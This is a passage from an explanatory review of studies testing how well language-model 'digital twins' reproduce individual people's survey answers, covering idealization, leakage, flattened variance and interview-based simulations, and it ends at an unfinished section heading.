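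The remaining rows are more mixed. The twins were more supportive of sustainability but slightly less supportive of government help for the poor, and more inclined to think people should take care of themselves. Peng and colleagues also count this belief in self-reliance as pro-human. The label covers both paying for other people's health care and expecting them to look after themselves, so it is hard to see which result would have contradicted it.

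The last two rows are evidence against moral idealization. They come from a gratitude experiment's control group, where people only described their morning routine. Twins in that group were less grateful than their humans and less concerned about people hurt by tariffs. In both cases, people gave high ratings and the twins' ratings were closer to the middle, as flattening would predict. If the twins had been nicer versions of their humans, they would have scored higher.

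The lean was clearer on values at work. In the study of hiring, 999 twins gave more weight than their humans to openness from company leaders (4.43 against 3.83), preferred a collaborative employer to a prestigious one more strongly, and gave slightly less weight to career development. The averages for work-life balance and flexible hours were practically the same. The twins also judged other people's motives less harshly. Human participants disapproved of someone who donates to both political parties, especially to help a business, while the twins disapproved less and sometimes approved.

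In an exploratory analysis, Peng and colleagues examined how the correlation for each outcome varied with the kind of question. It was significantly lower for the 55 outcomes with a socially desirable answer, such as willingness to donate organs. Descriptively, the twins also seemed more likely than people to give the desirable answer. People probably flatter themselves somewhat in surveys, so the twins may be even further from what people actually do.

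A study of news sharing suggests how this could happen. In it, 300 people rated how likely they were to share articles with different headlines, sources, political leanings and numbers of likes. When asked directly, they rated the source's importance at 5.19 out of 7, but its trustworthiness had no significant effect on what they said they would share. The twins, by contrast, favoured trustworthy sources in 69 per cent of comparisons. On this point they acted as people claim to act, which is not surprising for simulations built mostly from self-descriptions. But the twins' choices did not always match their own claims either. They rated likes as the least important feature, yet 99 per cent of them preferred an article with 2,000 likes to one with 20.

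### Attitudes to technology

The evidence that twins favour technology is weaker than the label suggests. In the hiring study, each participant read four job advertisements, two of which said that an algorithm would screen applicants. Mentioning the algorithm lowered people's ratings of the firm's fairness by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, but the twins' by only about 0.04. It also had a much smaller effect on the twins' belief that the firm would find the best applicants or had a sociable workplace than on people's. The effect on willingness to apply was small in both groups and did not differ significantly between them.

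The twins were therefore less averse to algorithms than people were, but not more positive about the process as a whole. They rated human screening 0.42 points less fair than people did, and still rated algorithmic screening about 0.16 points less fair. An employer who looked only at the twins' average ratings would conclude that applicants distrust hiring in general, while one who looked at the difference between the two kinds of screening would conclude that applicants hardly mind algorithms.

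About 1,200 people each rated how much one advertising practice violated their privacy. For personalized advertising based on tracking across websites, the average was 5.47 for people and 4.60 for twins. Three other conditions involved no tracking of past browsing, and one of those had no advertisements at all. In all three, every twin answered 1, meaning "not at all", while people's averages ranged from 1.74 to 2.66. The twins may have answered this way more because they took the descriptions literally than because they like technology. The human participants may have doubted that any website really doesn't track them.

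Twins also reported using platforms such as Netflix and TikTok less than people did. Peng and colleagues count this among the signs that the twins' answers present technology as a safe tool under human control. The lower reported use could just as well be a flattering account of how people spend their free time. In other studies, twins reported owning luxury products less often than the people they simulated (26 against 54 per cent) and preferred sparser, tidier rooms.

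The twins marked down ideas because they came from humans, which seems to conflict with the pro-human label. Participants and twins rated the creativity of ideas for health apps, some written by people and some by twins. One group knew nothing about the source, another knew that the ideas came from either people or AI, and a third knew the source of each idea. Without any information about the source, twins rated the human ideas slightly higher than the twins' ideas, at 3.31 against 3.21 out of 5.

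Twins rated human ideas 0.054 points lower when they knew that the ideas came from a human than without this information, but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level. There was a significant drop of 0.066 points in the group that knew only that the source might be human or AI. Twins in that group did not know which ideas were human, so they could not have been penalizing them for it. Human raters showed a similar drop of 0.074 points for the twins' ideas in the same condition. The evidence that twins are averse to human ideas is therefore weak, and it should not count for much against the greater trust in people that they showed elsewhere.

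### Perfect knowledge and famous experiments

Rational idealization is easiest to see where a question has a correct answer. In the fees study, people chose among four definitions of charges such as a hotel's "resort fee". They got 51.75 per cent right, and their twins got 99.88 per cent. Average ratings of how fair the fees were were almost identical, at 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins, although the twins' ratings varied half as much. A company could therefore use the twins to learn roughly how fair customers find its fees on average, but it would greatly overestimate how many customers understand them.

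Other studies had similar results. Twins knew more than their human counterparts about how recommendation algorithms work and were more likely to choose what to watch in order to influence later recommendations. They also picked the better answer more often in a study of quantitative judgement. Two hundred twins scored higher than their human counterparts on a test of creative thinking, and human judges rated the twins' app ideas slightly more creative.

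Peng and colleagues also tested the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option to a choice makes the option that beats it more popular. A strictly rational buyer would ignore the inferior option. With newly written choices between printers, televisions and phone plans, people showed the effect and twins did not. Even before the inferior option was added, twins chose the option it was meant to promote much more often than people did. This left less room for an effect to appear, so the result is not clear evidence of hyper-rationality.

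The results for default options are harder to explain by rationality alone. People often keep whatever choice someone else has made for them. One experiment, using the exact wording of a famous 2003 study, asked participants whether they wanted to be organ donors when the default was either to donate or not to donate. The other asked whether participants would keep or switch to a green energy supplier. The 600 human participants showed a strong default effect for green energy and none for organ donation. Their twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and no significant one for energy.

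Peng and colleagues suspect *leakage*, meaning that the model's training data already contained material about the test. This would explain why the twins reproduced the published result of the organ donation study when the human participants did not. Leakage can also make twins look generous. Overall, 71 per cent of twins agreed to be donors, compared with 59 per cent of people, but most of the gap came from the group for whom donation was the default, where the figures were 88 and 61 per cent. The twins' answers may reflect the psychology literature more than generosity.

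The contrast between the two experiments is not clear evidence of leakage. The green energy test, which the paper calls a novel paradigm, adapted a published 2008 study and changed the company names. For leakage to explain the different results, either the organ donation study must have left a much stronger trace in the training data, or the new company names must have been enough to hide the connection to the 2008 study. Both are plausible, but other differences between organ donation and electricity choices could also explain the results.

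A study of misinformation raises the same problem. Earlier research found that asking people to think about accuracy made them favour true political headlines over false ones more strongly when deciding what to share. With entertaining headlines, such prompts had no detectable effect on 1,003 people, but they widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.61 and 0.44 points among the twins, on a six-point scale. The researchers described the twins as "idealized rational agents". But without a prompt, the twins were no better than people at favouring true headlines, and they were more willing to share headlines overall. They became more discerning only when given an accuracy prompt from the published experiment. Leakage would explain this pattern at least as well as a general concern for truth.

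Even specialists would struggle to correct for such errors by judgement. Peng and colleagues had 68 people, including academics and managers, forecast the results of five of the experiments. The 95 per cent confidence intervals around the average forecasts contained the real effect among people in all five, but the effect among twins in only two.

### Reasoning biases and personality scores

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that five of six models reproduced fewer than half of the effects from the 16 reasoning experiments in Twin-2K-500. These experiments are among the most famous, so twins should do well on them if leakage always pushes twins towards famous results. The six models included more recent ones, and an effect counted as reproduced if the twins matched what the survey's own participants had done. Gemma-4-31B reproduced 5 of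 the 16 effects, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b 6 each, two versions of DeepSeek V3 7 each, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 11.

In many of the failures, the models were more rational than people. In one task, people repeatedly predict a random event with two possible outcomes, one more common than the other. Always choosing the more common outcome gives the most correct predictions, but only 30 per cent of people did so, while all the models did. In another task, seeing a high or low number first is expected to pull people's estimates towards it. The number hardly affected the models' estimates, and three of the models gave the correct count of African countries, 54, in at least 93 per cent of cases.

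Leakage can therefore lead a twin to give either the human error described in psychology textbooks or the correct answer, since the training data contain both, and it is hard to predict which one a twin will give. The organ donation question has no correct answer, which may be why the twins reproduced the published human result there. This is a guess, since Zhang and Ma did not test it.

Two other results show that a missing human bias is not always a sign of better reasoning. People tend to continue with something because they have already paid for it, which economists call the sunk cost fallacy. In five of the six models, past spending made the twins less likely to continue, whereas a rational agent would have ignored it. In a scenario about accepting a vaccine, five of the models refused in 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of cases, compared with about 45 per cent of people. The twins may have weighed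 the risks better, or the models may just tend to accept vaccines regardless of whom they are simulating.

Zhang and Ma also had twins complete two questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions). The relevance of the information given to the twins mattered more than the amount. Twins given only a person's answers closely related to these traits did nearly as well as twins given the full record, while twins given only demographics did much worse. These results are more encouraging for detailed personas than the mega-study's accuracy scores, probably because the survey's personality scales overlap far more with the Big Five than with opinions about hotel fees.

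The twins also answered personality tests more consistently than real people did. Several questions in such a test measure the same trait, and the strength of each question's link to the trait is called its loading. In every comparison, some loadings differed between people and twins. More than half of the questions had significantly different loadings, often because the twins' were stronger. So a twin that called itself talkative was more likely than a real person to give the other answers expected of an extravert.

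Idealized personalities would score too high on agreeableness and conscientiousness and too low on neuroticism. The twins' average trait scores differed from people's, and correcting each question for its average error largely removed the difference. But the correction doesn't show whether the scores had been too high or too low, so it isn't evidence that twins have more desirable personalities. The clearer pattern was that errors became more negative as people's own answers rose, so high answers came out too low relative to low ones. This would make anxious people's twins too calm and calm people's twins too anxious. Almost any imperfect prediction has this property, and it was weakest when the model had the full record.

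## What twins predict once the average answer is removed

In the mega-study, simulations given no information about a person came almost as close to that person's answers as twins built from 500 of them. Most of the twins' accuracy evidently comes from predicting how people in general answer a question. To measure how much comes from this average answer and how much the twins add, Ahn and colleagues rescored simulations from four sources: the mega-study, the Twin-2K-500 survey behind it, the 2016 election survey that Argyle and colleagues had simulated with GPT-3, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social-science experiments with more than 400,000 participants.

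### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn and colleagues first converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 100, so that a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes 50. They then split it in three steps:

answer = item mean + deviation

deviation = stable signal + noise

stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

The deviation is how far someone answers above or below the average for that question. When the same person answers again some weeks later, part of the deviation comes back (the stable signal) and part does not (the noise). Some people answer most questions higher than others do, and this general tendency is the person signal. The person-by-item signal is whatever else is stable, such as one person's unusual dislike of one policy. For person *p*, question *q* and occasion *t*:

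*z*(*p*, *q*, *t*) = *m*(*q*) + *θ*(*p*) + *γ*(*p*, *q*) + *e*(*p*, *q*, *t*)

Here *m* is the item mean, *θ* the person signal, *γ* the person-by-item signal and *e* the noise.

Suppose an invented woman answers three questions twice, a month apart:

| Question | Item mean | First answer | Second answer | Stable signal | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise in first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
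| Trust in strangers | 70 | 85 | 75 | +10 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Support for higher taxes | 50 | 30 | 40 | −15 | +5 | −20 | −5 |
| Interest in a new phone | 30 | 50 | 50 | +20 | +5 | +15 | 0 |

Her stable signal on each question is the average of her two deviations. Her general tendency is the average of the three stable signals, +5. Her first answer on taxes is therefore 50 + 5 − 20 − 5 = 30. Someone who knew nothing about her could guess the item mean for all three of her first answers. Those guesses would miss by 15, 20 and 20 points, an accuracy of about 82 out of 100.

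In reality, an average of two answers still contains some noise. Ahn and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating how large each part is across about 2,000 people, without assigning exact values to anyone. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions equals the stable share of the variance:

stable share = Var(*θ* + *γ*) / Var(*θ* + *γ* + *e*)

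To score a simulation, they subtract the human item mean from both the human answer *h* and the simulated answer *s*, then square the correlation between the remainders across all pairs of people and questions:

de-meaned *R*² = corr²[*h*(*p*, *q*) − *m*(*q*), *s*(*p*, *q*) − *m*(*q*)]

A model that gives everyone the item mean has no deviations left to correlate, so it earns nothing on this score.

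### The average answer against the model

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the item mean | De-meaned *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1, full persona | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

(The definition of accuracy differs between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.)

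Guessing the item mean beat the model in all four cases. In Twin-2K-500, the guess reached 92.6 per cent of people's own retest accuracy, and the twins reached 89.0 per cent.

The comparison puts the twins at a disadvantage, because the item mean comes from other people's real answers to the same question. A researcher who already has those answers has little need for a simulation to estimate the average. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) left out such baselines for this reason. Twins may therefore still be useful to someone with no human data, but an accuracy of 73 or 76 is no evidence that they capture individuals.

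Twins capture a small amount of information specific to the person they simulate. When Ahn and colleagues paired each participant in the mega-study with another participant's twin, de-meaned *R*² fell from 4.44 per cent to at most 0.036 per cent across 10,000 random reassignments.

The election survey, which used GPT-3, gave the best result. GPT-3 was also the only one of the four models whose answers varied about as much as real people's, with a typical spread ratio of 0.99, compared with 0.49 to 0.63 for the others. The rescoring covers four attitude questions and leaves out the votes, for which the original study is best known. GPT-3's predictions explained 21 per cent of the variance in ideology and 19 per cent in party identification. Party and ideology are closely linked in the United States, so a backstory that gives one makes the other easier to predict. The predictions explained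 only 5 per cent of the variance in political interest and 0.05 per cent in patriotism, so despite their realistic spread they hardly distinguished patriotic people from unpatriotic ones.

### How much of a person is there to predict

Twin-2K-500 participants answered 49 suitable questions twice, about four weeks apart, so their answers can be used to separate stable signal from noise. Stable signal made up 61.2 per cent of the variance in their deviations from the average answer, with only 6.4 percentage points from general tendencies and 54.8 from the person-by-item signal. Low scores would be unsurprising if the deviations were mostly noise instead. However, some participants may have remembered and repeated their first answers, which would make their views look more stable than they are.

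The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only 10 per cent of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58 per cent of it. (Noise in those earlier answers keeps the figure below 100.)

The equivalent estimate for the mega-study is 9 per cent, but it is less certain. Participants answered those questions only once, so Ahn and colleagues assumed that the stable share was again 61.2 per cent. If that share were 40 per cent, the twins would have recovered about 16 per cent of the person-by-item signal, which is better but still low.

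Twins predicted people's own policy views far better than anything else. On ten questions about support for particular policies, they recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of person-by-item signal. They recovered 1.5 of 33.9 points on ten questions about how many other people support those policies, and 0.4 of 49.7 on the remaining 29 questions. A record of someone's party, ideology and values is much more useful for predicting their views on taxes than for predicting whether they will make a particular reasoning error.

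Suchecki and Florès found a similar dependence on closely related facts in their simulations of European survey respondents. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70 per cent in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. The fact closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When the researchers removed the most influential fact from the persona, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Describing the answers to all 15 questions took nearly ten independent patterns for people and about five for either model.

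### Missing information or unused information

Ahn and colleagues could not establish whether the records lack the necessary information or the language model fails to use it, but both seem to be true. They fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same records, and it reached a de-meaned *R*² of 9.0 per cent in the mega-study and 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the twins' scores. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, but it still explained only about a quarter of the stable signal in Twin-2K-500. Much of what makes people different may therefore not be in the records, at least in a form that a linear model can find.

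*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) gives a clearer example of unused information. The task was to predict whether Twin-2K-500 participants would buy various products at a stated price. An automated procedure selected seven relevant questions from the record, about restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and wrote a rule for when each should affect the prediction. Given only these answers and rules, GPT-5.4 nano predicted 62.3 and 62.6 per cent of purchase answers correctly in two survey waves, compared with 57.3 and 55.8 per cent from the full transcript. Larger models given the full transcript did not significantly beat the shorter version.

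The test used 30 people and 20 products not used to develop the rule, so the procedure had not just memorized their answers. But it had chosen the rule by checking predictions against other people's real purchase answers, so some of the gain could come from estimating how often people buy more accurately, rather than from predicting better who buys. People agreed with their own earlier answers 85 per cent of the time, still well above the accuracy of the predictions.

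A less selective reorganization had a smaller benefit. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) rewrote each record as three profiles covering the person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences. This raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points in two small GPT-5.4 models, mostly on the pricing questions. Letting the model infer more about the person while it wrote the profiles made no detectable difference.

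The best evidence that richer records help comes from the German household panel. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the questions by how much people's answers vary, then gave the twins more and more of these answers. Accuracy and correlation across people both rose, with smaller gains after the first three quarters of the material. The highest correlation was 0.59, compared with about 0.2 in the mega-study. Average answers cannot produce this result, because the correlation is calculated separately for each question.

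The two findings are compatible if the German twins' records were more closely related to their test questions than the mega-study's were. The 183 German test questions came from the same broad household survey as the records, whereas the mega-study's questions covered new topics such as hidden fees and news sharing. In a household survey, a person's employment, household and income constrain many of their other answers. If this explanation is right, a company could use twins with some confidence to fill gaps in its existing customer surveys, but should expect much less accurate answers on new topics.

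Jia and colleagues found a smaller benefit in a Dutch panel, using answers from before 2023 to predict later ones. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of answers with no persona, 50.7 per cent with background facts, 52.1 per cent with a summary of earlier answers, and 53.1 per cent when the prompt also included the earlier answers closest in meaning to the question. Predictions were best for questions on which people mostly agree and for people with common patterns of answers, as one would expect if the models mainly know the typical answer. The interview-based simulations of Park and colleagues do beat the most common answer, so the result of the item-mean comparison need not hold for every simulation.

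### Fine-tuning restored the spread and lost the person

Flattening looks like something that training on human answers should cure. Two of the datasets allow a comparison of the same model before and after such training:

| | Mega-study, before → after | Twin-2K-500, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Median spread ratio | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in percentage points | 4.31 → 1.71 | 5.67 → 0.52 |
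| Correlation between simulated and human item means | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Average gap between item means, out of 100 | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |

In the mega-study, fine-tuning almost removed the flattening but also lost more than half of the person-by-item signal. Adding a random number to every prediction would have both effects. By a rough calculation, enough random variation to raise the spread ratio from 0.63 to 0.93 would cut the recovered signal from 4.31 points to about 2.0, close to the observed 1.71. The extra variety in the fine-tuned answers therefore seems mostly unrelated to real differences between the individuals.

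Extra variation cannot explain the result in Twin-2K-500, where the spread increased less. The same calculation predicts a fall to only about 3.7 points there, but almost all the signal disappeared. Training on other people's answers may have weakened the model's use of the persona, though Ahn and colleagues did not test this. Peng and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, which may explain why its averages in the mega-study got worse. At a higher temperature, fine-tuning widened the gap between item means only from 8.0 to 10.2 points.

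In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model reached a de-meaned *R*² of 7.6 per cent on the 170 studies used to train it, but only 0.7 per cent on 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, scored 1.5 per cent on the first set and 1.8 per cent on the second. Little of what the fine-tuned model learned from its training studies helped it predict people in new ones. The new studies are the relevant test because a twin has to answer questions that nobody has yet asked the person.

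### Why this cannot settle whether twins are idealized

Low scores on deviations show that twins are poor copies of individuals, but do not show whether they are nicer or more rational than those individuals. An error that every twin shares appears in the item mean, which de-meaning removes. If every twin trusted strangers exactly 20 points more than its human, subtracting each group's average from its answers would leave two identical sets of deviations. De-meaned *R*² would then be 100 per cent, even though every twin was idealized.

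Ahn and colleagues' main score subtracts the human average from both the twins' and the humans' answers, so any error the twins share remains in their deviations. A constant error does not affect the correlation, and an error that varies from question to question only lowers it, whichever direction the twins err in. Subtracting each side's own average instead raised the mega-study result from 4.44 to 5.70 per cent. Errors in the twins' averages had therefore hidden a little of their ability to predict how individuals differ.

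Idealization would appear in the average answers themselves. In the mega-study, the simulated and human item means differed by 8.6 points on average. On whether most people can be trusted, the twins were more trusting than the humans, and the gap reported by Peng and colleagues comes to about 24 points on the same scale, nearly three times the average gap. But the 8.6-point average ignores direction, so it isn't evidence that the twins' answers lean the same way across items.

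Ahn and colleagues also split the distance between the human and simulated distributions of answers into differences in average, spread and shape. Across the mega-study questions, the median share of the squared distance was 17 per cent for the average, 36 per cent for spread and 33 per cent for shape. (These are separate medians, so they do not add up to 100.) Idealization could thus explain only a minor part of the mismatch on most of those questions. In Twin-2K-500, the average had the largest share, at 37 per cent.

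A disagreeable person's twin can also come out too nice just because the model pulls extreme scores toward the middle, without any general bias toward niceness. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three open models complete a personality questionnaire based on a person's Facebook posts. Answers based on the posts were not consistently better than the models' default answers. The models often placed people with very high or low scores near the middle, or predicted one extreme well and the other badly. A proper test needs to measure both the direction of the average error and how well each twin's deviation from the average matches its human's.

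### Can twins reduce the number of people a study needs?

A shared error matters less if researchers can measure and subtract it. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ask whether twins can then replace some of a study's participants. They define *statistical substitutability* as the extent to which twins can reduce the human data needed for a valid estimate of a particular quantity. Twins meet this standard if a smaller human sample, combined with the twins' predictions, gives an estimate at least as precise as the full human sample.

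The method, called prediction-powered inference, surveys some people and also simulates them, then simulates others without surveying them:

estimate = *λ* × (average twin answer among people not surveyed) + average of (human answer − *λ* × twin answer) among people surveyed

The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the twins count. If all twins are 10 points too trusting, the first term becomes 10*λ* too high and the second 10*λ* too low, so the error cancels. The twins reduce the uncertainty only if they also predict who will answer above or below average. With *n* people surveyed, *N* people represented only by twins, and a correlation *ρ* between human and twin answers, the largest possible reduction in variance is

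*ρ*² / (1 + *n*/*N*)

For an experiment, *ρ* has to be the correlation within each condition. Otherwise, a twin could score well just by reacting to the treatment as people do on average.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 comparisons from the reasoning experiments in Twin-2K-500 and found a median correlation of 0.028. In a framing experiment, which tests whether describing the same choice differently changes people's decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, a fairly good match. But the correlation within conditions was 0.003, so the twins' answers gave practically no information about which people would depart from the average.

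The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect went in the opposite direction from people's. Even with unlimited twins, that correlation would reduce the variance by only 6.7 per cent, so a study planned for 1,000 people would still need about 933. The correlation would have to be about 0.32 to make up for a 10 per cent shortfall in participants, and no comparison reached that level. In a smaller design, with 114 of 128 planned participants, the best comparison appeared to make up for the missing participants in 17.8 per cent of repeated samples. Those successes depended on chance, because each required a higher correlation in the sample than in the full data.

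The researchers then tried a topic that should suit personas better, because party membership obviously matters to it. An earlier study had asked 1,056 American partisans how warmly they felt towards each party, how human they considered its members, and how they thought the other side would answer. In all three model families tested, newer models came closer to the human averages. But the highest average correlation with individuals' answers, from GPT-5.4, was only 0.22. The best possible reduction in variance was 6.9 per cent, and richer personas did not consistently make the averages more accurate.

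Correcting the averages was much easier. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's error using some of the original study's participants, then applied the correction to twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants. The Twin-2K-500 participants had never answered these questions, so the researchers used the original study's results as the benchmark. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average difference from the benchmark fell from 46.6 points to 15.0 with 25 human participants and to 3.5 with 500. For Llama 4 Scout, it fell only from 39.9 points to 31.8 with 25 and to 29.5 with 500.

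## Simulations built from two-hour interviews

The strongest evidence that a language model can simulate a particular person comes from Park and colleagues, who interviewed people at length about their lives. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, written for policymakers, explains that they used long interviews because they think people's attitudes depend on many idiosyncratic factors that a short list of traits misses. In an open interview, people choose what to emphasize, and follow-up questions can bring out the reasons behind an answer.

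In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer. Recruiters used quotas to roughly match the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Park and colleagues borrowed the interview script from the American Voices Project, an existing study of American life, so that they could not tailor it to their own tests. The interview starts with the person's life story, then covers neighbourhood, work, health, the police, politics, religion and money. The AI added about 80 follow-up questions per interview, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

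Participants then answered a 44-item Big Five personality questionnaire and the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Comparing the two rounds shows how consistent each person is.

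### What "85 per cent as accurate" means

The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o and became known for reporting that the interview-based simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. Stanford HAI wrote in *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) that a personality could be "captured and brought to life inside an artificial mind". The 85 per cent figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's retest agreement, calculated for each person and then averaged, so it does not mean that the simulations got 85 answers in 100 right.

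In the 2026 revision, the GPT-4o simulations match 65.6 per cent of people's answers, and people match 79.5 per cent of their own. This gives a ratio of 83 per cent. (The revision leaves out 27 survey questions that the interview had more or less asked already.)

Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone is right 59.3 per cent of the time, which is about 75 per cent of retest agreement. The ratio can also hide a shortfall. It is 1.00 for the best personality simulations in the revision, although their correlation with people's trait scores was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for people's own earlier scores. This is probably because people who answered inconsistently have very small denominators, which inflate the average. The revision's main text now reports raw accuracy next to retest agreement and leaves the ratios to the supplement.

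The revision also corrects several errors. The most serious was a formula mistake that inflated one of the experiments' effects by a factor of about 23. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes, reported as 0.98 in the 2024 version, is 0.68 after correction.

### Accuracy with a newer model

For the revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested them on 150 GSS questions, counting only exact matches.

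| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy on the GSS |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

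The demographic profile, which included party and ideology, predicted people's answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview closed half the gap between that guess and people's own consistency. Adding the survey answers closed two thirds of it.

This is much better than the mega-study's result, and the combined simulation also does better relative to ordinary statistical methods. Park and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each of a person's answers from their other survey answers and demographic traits, using about 840 other participants' answers to the same question. The trees reached 72.6 per cent. The combined simulation did as well without seeing anyone's answer to that question, whereas the mega-study's twins only matched a similar method trained on far fewer people.

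The simulations built from survey answers probably did better because their material was closer to the test questions, as in the German household panel. In a check on 100 participants with GPT-4o, they scored 64.3 per cent when the researchers withheld only the target question and 60.2 per cent when they withheld the whole block of related questions.

Some of the interviews' advantage comes from looking up facts in the transcripts. Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judged that they stated the answer to 10.5 per cent of the survey questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4 per cent. For example, someone who mentions being on disability for 17 years has implied that they have no supervisor at work. The transcripts stated or implied the answers to 70 per cent of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26 per cent of those about political attitudes and votes. Using this information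 is a legitimate way to predict answers, but it means accuracy would be lower on topics the interview didn't cover. The interview simulations still beat the demographic ones by about 5 percentage points on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor implied.

The way people talk seems to matter little to accuracy, which fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent when the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary. Randomly deleting 80 per cent of the interview lowered accuracy to 67.1 per cent, so a much shorter interview might be nearly as useful.

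Fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same questions gave the best result, but only when combined with rich material. The same model fine-tuned with demographic profiles reached just 62.2 per cent. In the mega-study, where fine-tuning weakened the link between twins and their humans, the fine-tuned model was tested on new questions. The test here was much easier because only the people were new and the questions were familiar.

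On personality, the correlation between simulated and real trait scores rose from 0.73 for simulations given a demographic profile to 0.86 for those given interview and survey answers. This correlation compares the five traits within one person, so much of it can come from matching the average person's profile, as Ahn and colleagues warned. The demographic simulations reached 0.73 even though their average error, 0.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, was no smaller than the error from giving everyone the sample's average trait scores. Simulations given both interview and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when people answered a second time, so they picked up something about the individual. The interview simulations' ranking of people on each trait correlated 0.56 with the real ranking, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

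### Eight distortions

A simulation can be fairly accurate about individuals and still misrepresent them as a group. Park and colleagues collected eight such distortions from earlier research, including the mega-study, and measured how far richer material reduced each one:

share of gap closed = (demographic value − richer value) / (demographic value − human value)

| Distortion | Demographic profile | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
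|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages (error in human standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed variance (spread ratio) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions (in answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-constraint (average correlation between two questions) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension (share of variance it explains) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
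| Ideological sorting (average correlation of attitudes with ideology) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects (simulated effect / human effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality (excess towards the most profitable choice) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median share of the gap closed was 53.5 per cent, and 69.3 per cent for the fine-tuned model. The researchers had not preregistered these measures. Richer material roughly halved seven of the eight distortions but had no measurable effect on the eighth, hyper-rationality.

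The remaining flattening is a minor fault. The combined simulations had a spread ratio of 0.87, close to the decision trees' 0.85, which is about the variation you would expect from an accurate forecaster with the same kind of information. The caricature is harder to excuse. The simulations still make a person who is conservative about taxes too reliably conservative on other issues. Correlations between pairs of attitudes were 1.74 times as strong in the combined simulations as among people, compared with 1.45 times in the trees' predictions.

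Newer models do not necessarily preserve more of the variation between people. Given only a demographic profile, GPT-4o produced answers with 94 per cent of the spread of the human answers, while Opus 5.5 produced answers with 70 per cent, although Opus 5.5 was more accurate about individuals. Part of GPT-4o's variety was noise, since its interview simulations gave the same answer on a second run only 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for Opus 5.5.

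The inflated effects were sometimes extreme. In one experiment, participants imagined working as typists with more or less power over their clients, and decided whether to offer a potential client a free sample. Power had a modest effect on people's decisions, 0.33 standard deviations. Among the demographic simulations, all 513 in one group made the same choice, which only one of 539 in the other group made. The effect fell to 1.62 standard deviations in the combined simulations, still about five times too large. A researcher who used the interview simulations to choose sample sizes would recruit between 3 and 20 people per group for experiments that need 21 to 145.

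Richer material did help in an experiment on willingness to harm a stranger described in dehumanizing terms. The participants showed no detectable effect. The demographic simulations showed a significant effect, and the combined simulations did not. But five experiments are too few to show how often simulations would produce a false effect.

Someone who only needs the distribution of answers to an existing survey question may not need a simulation. Public data from the 2022 GSS was closer to the participants' answers as a group than any of the prompted simulations.

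### More like the person than the default

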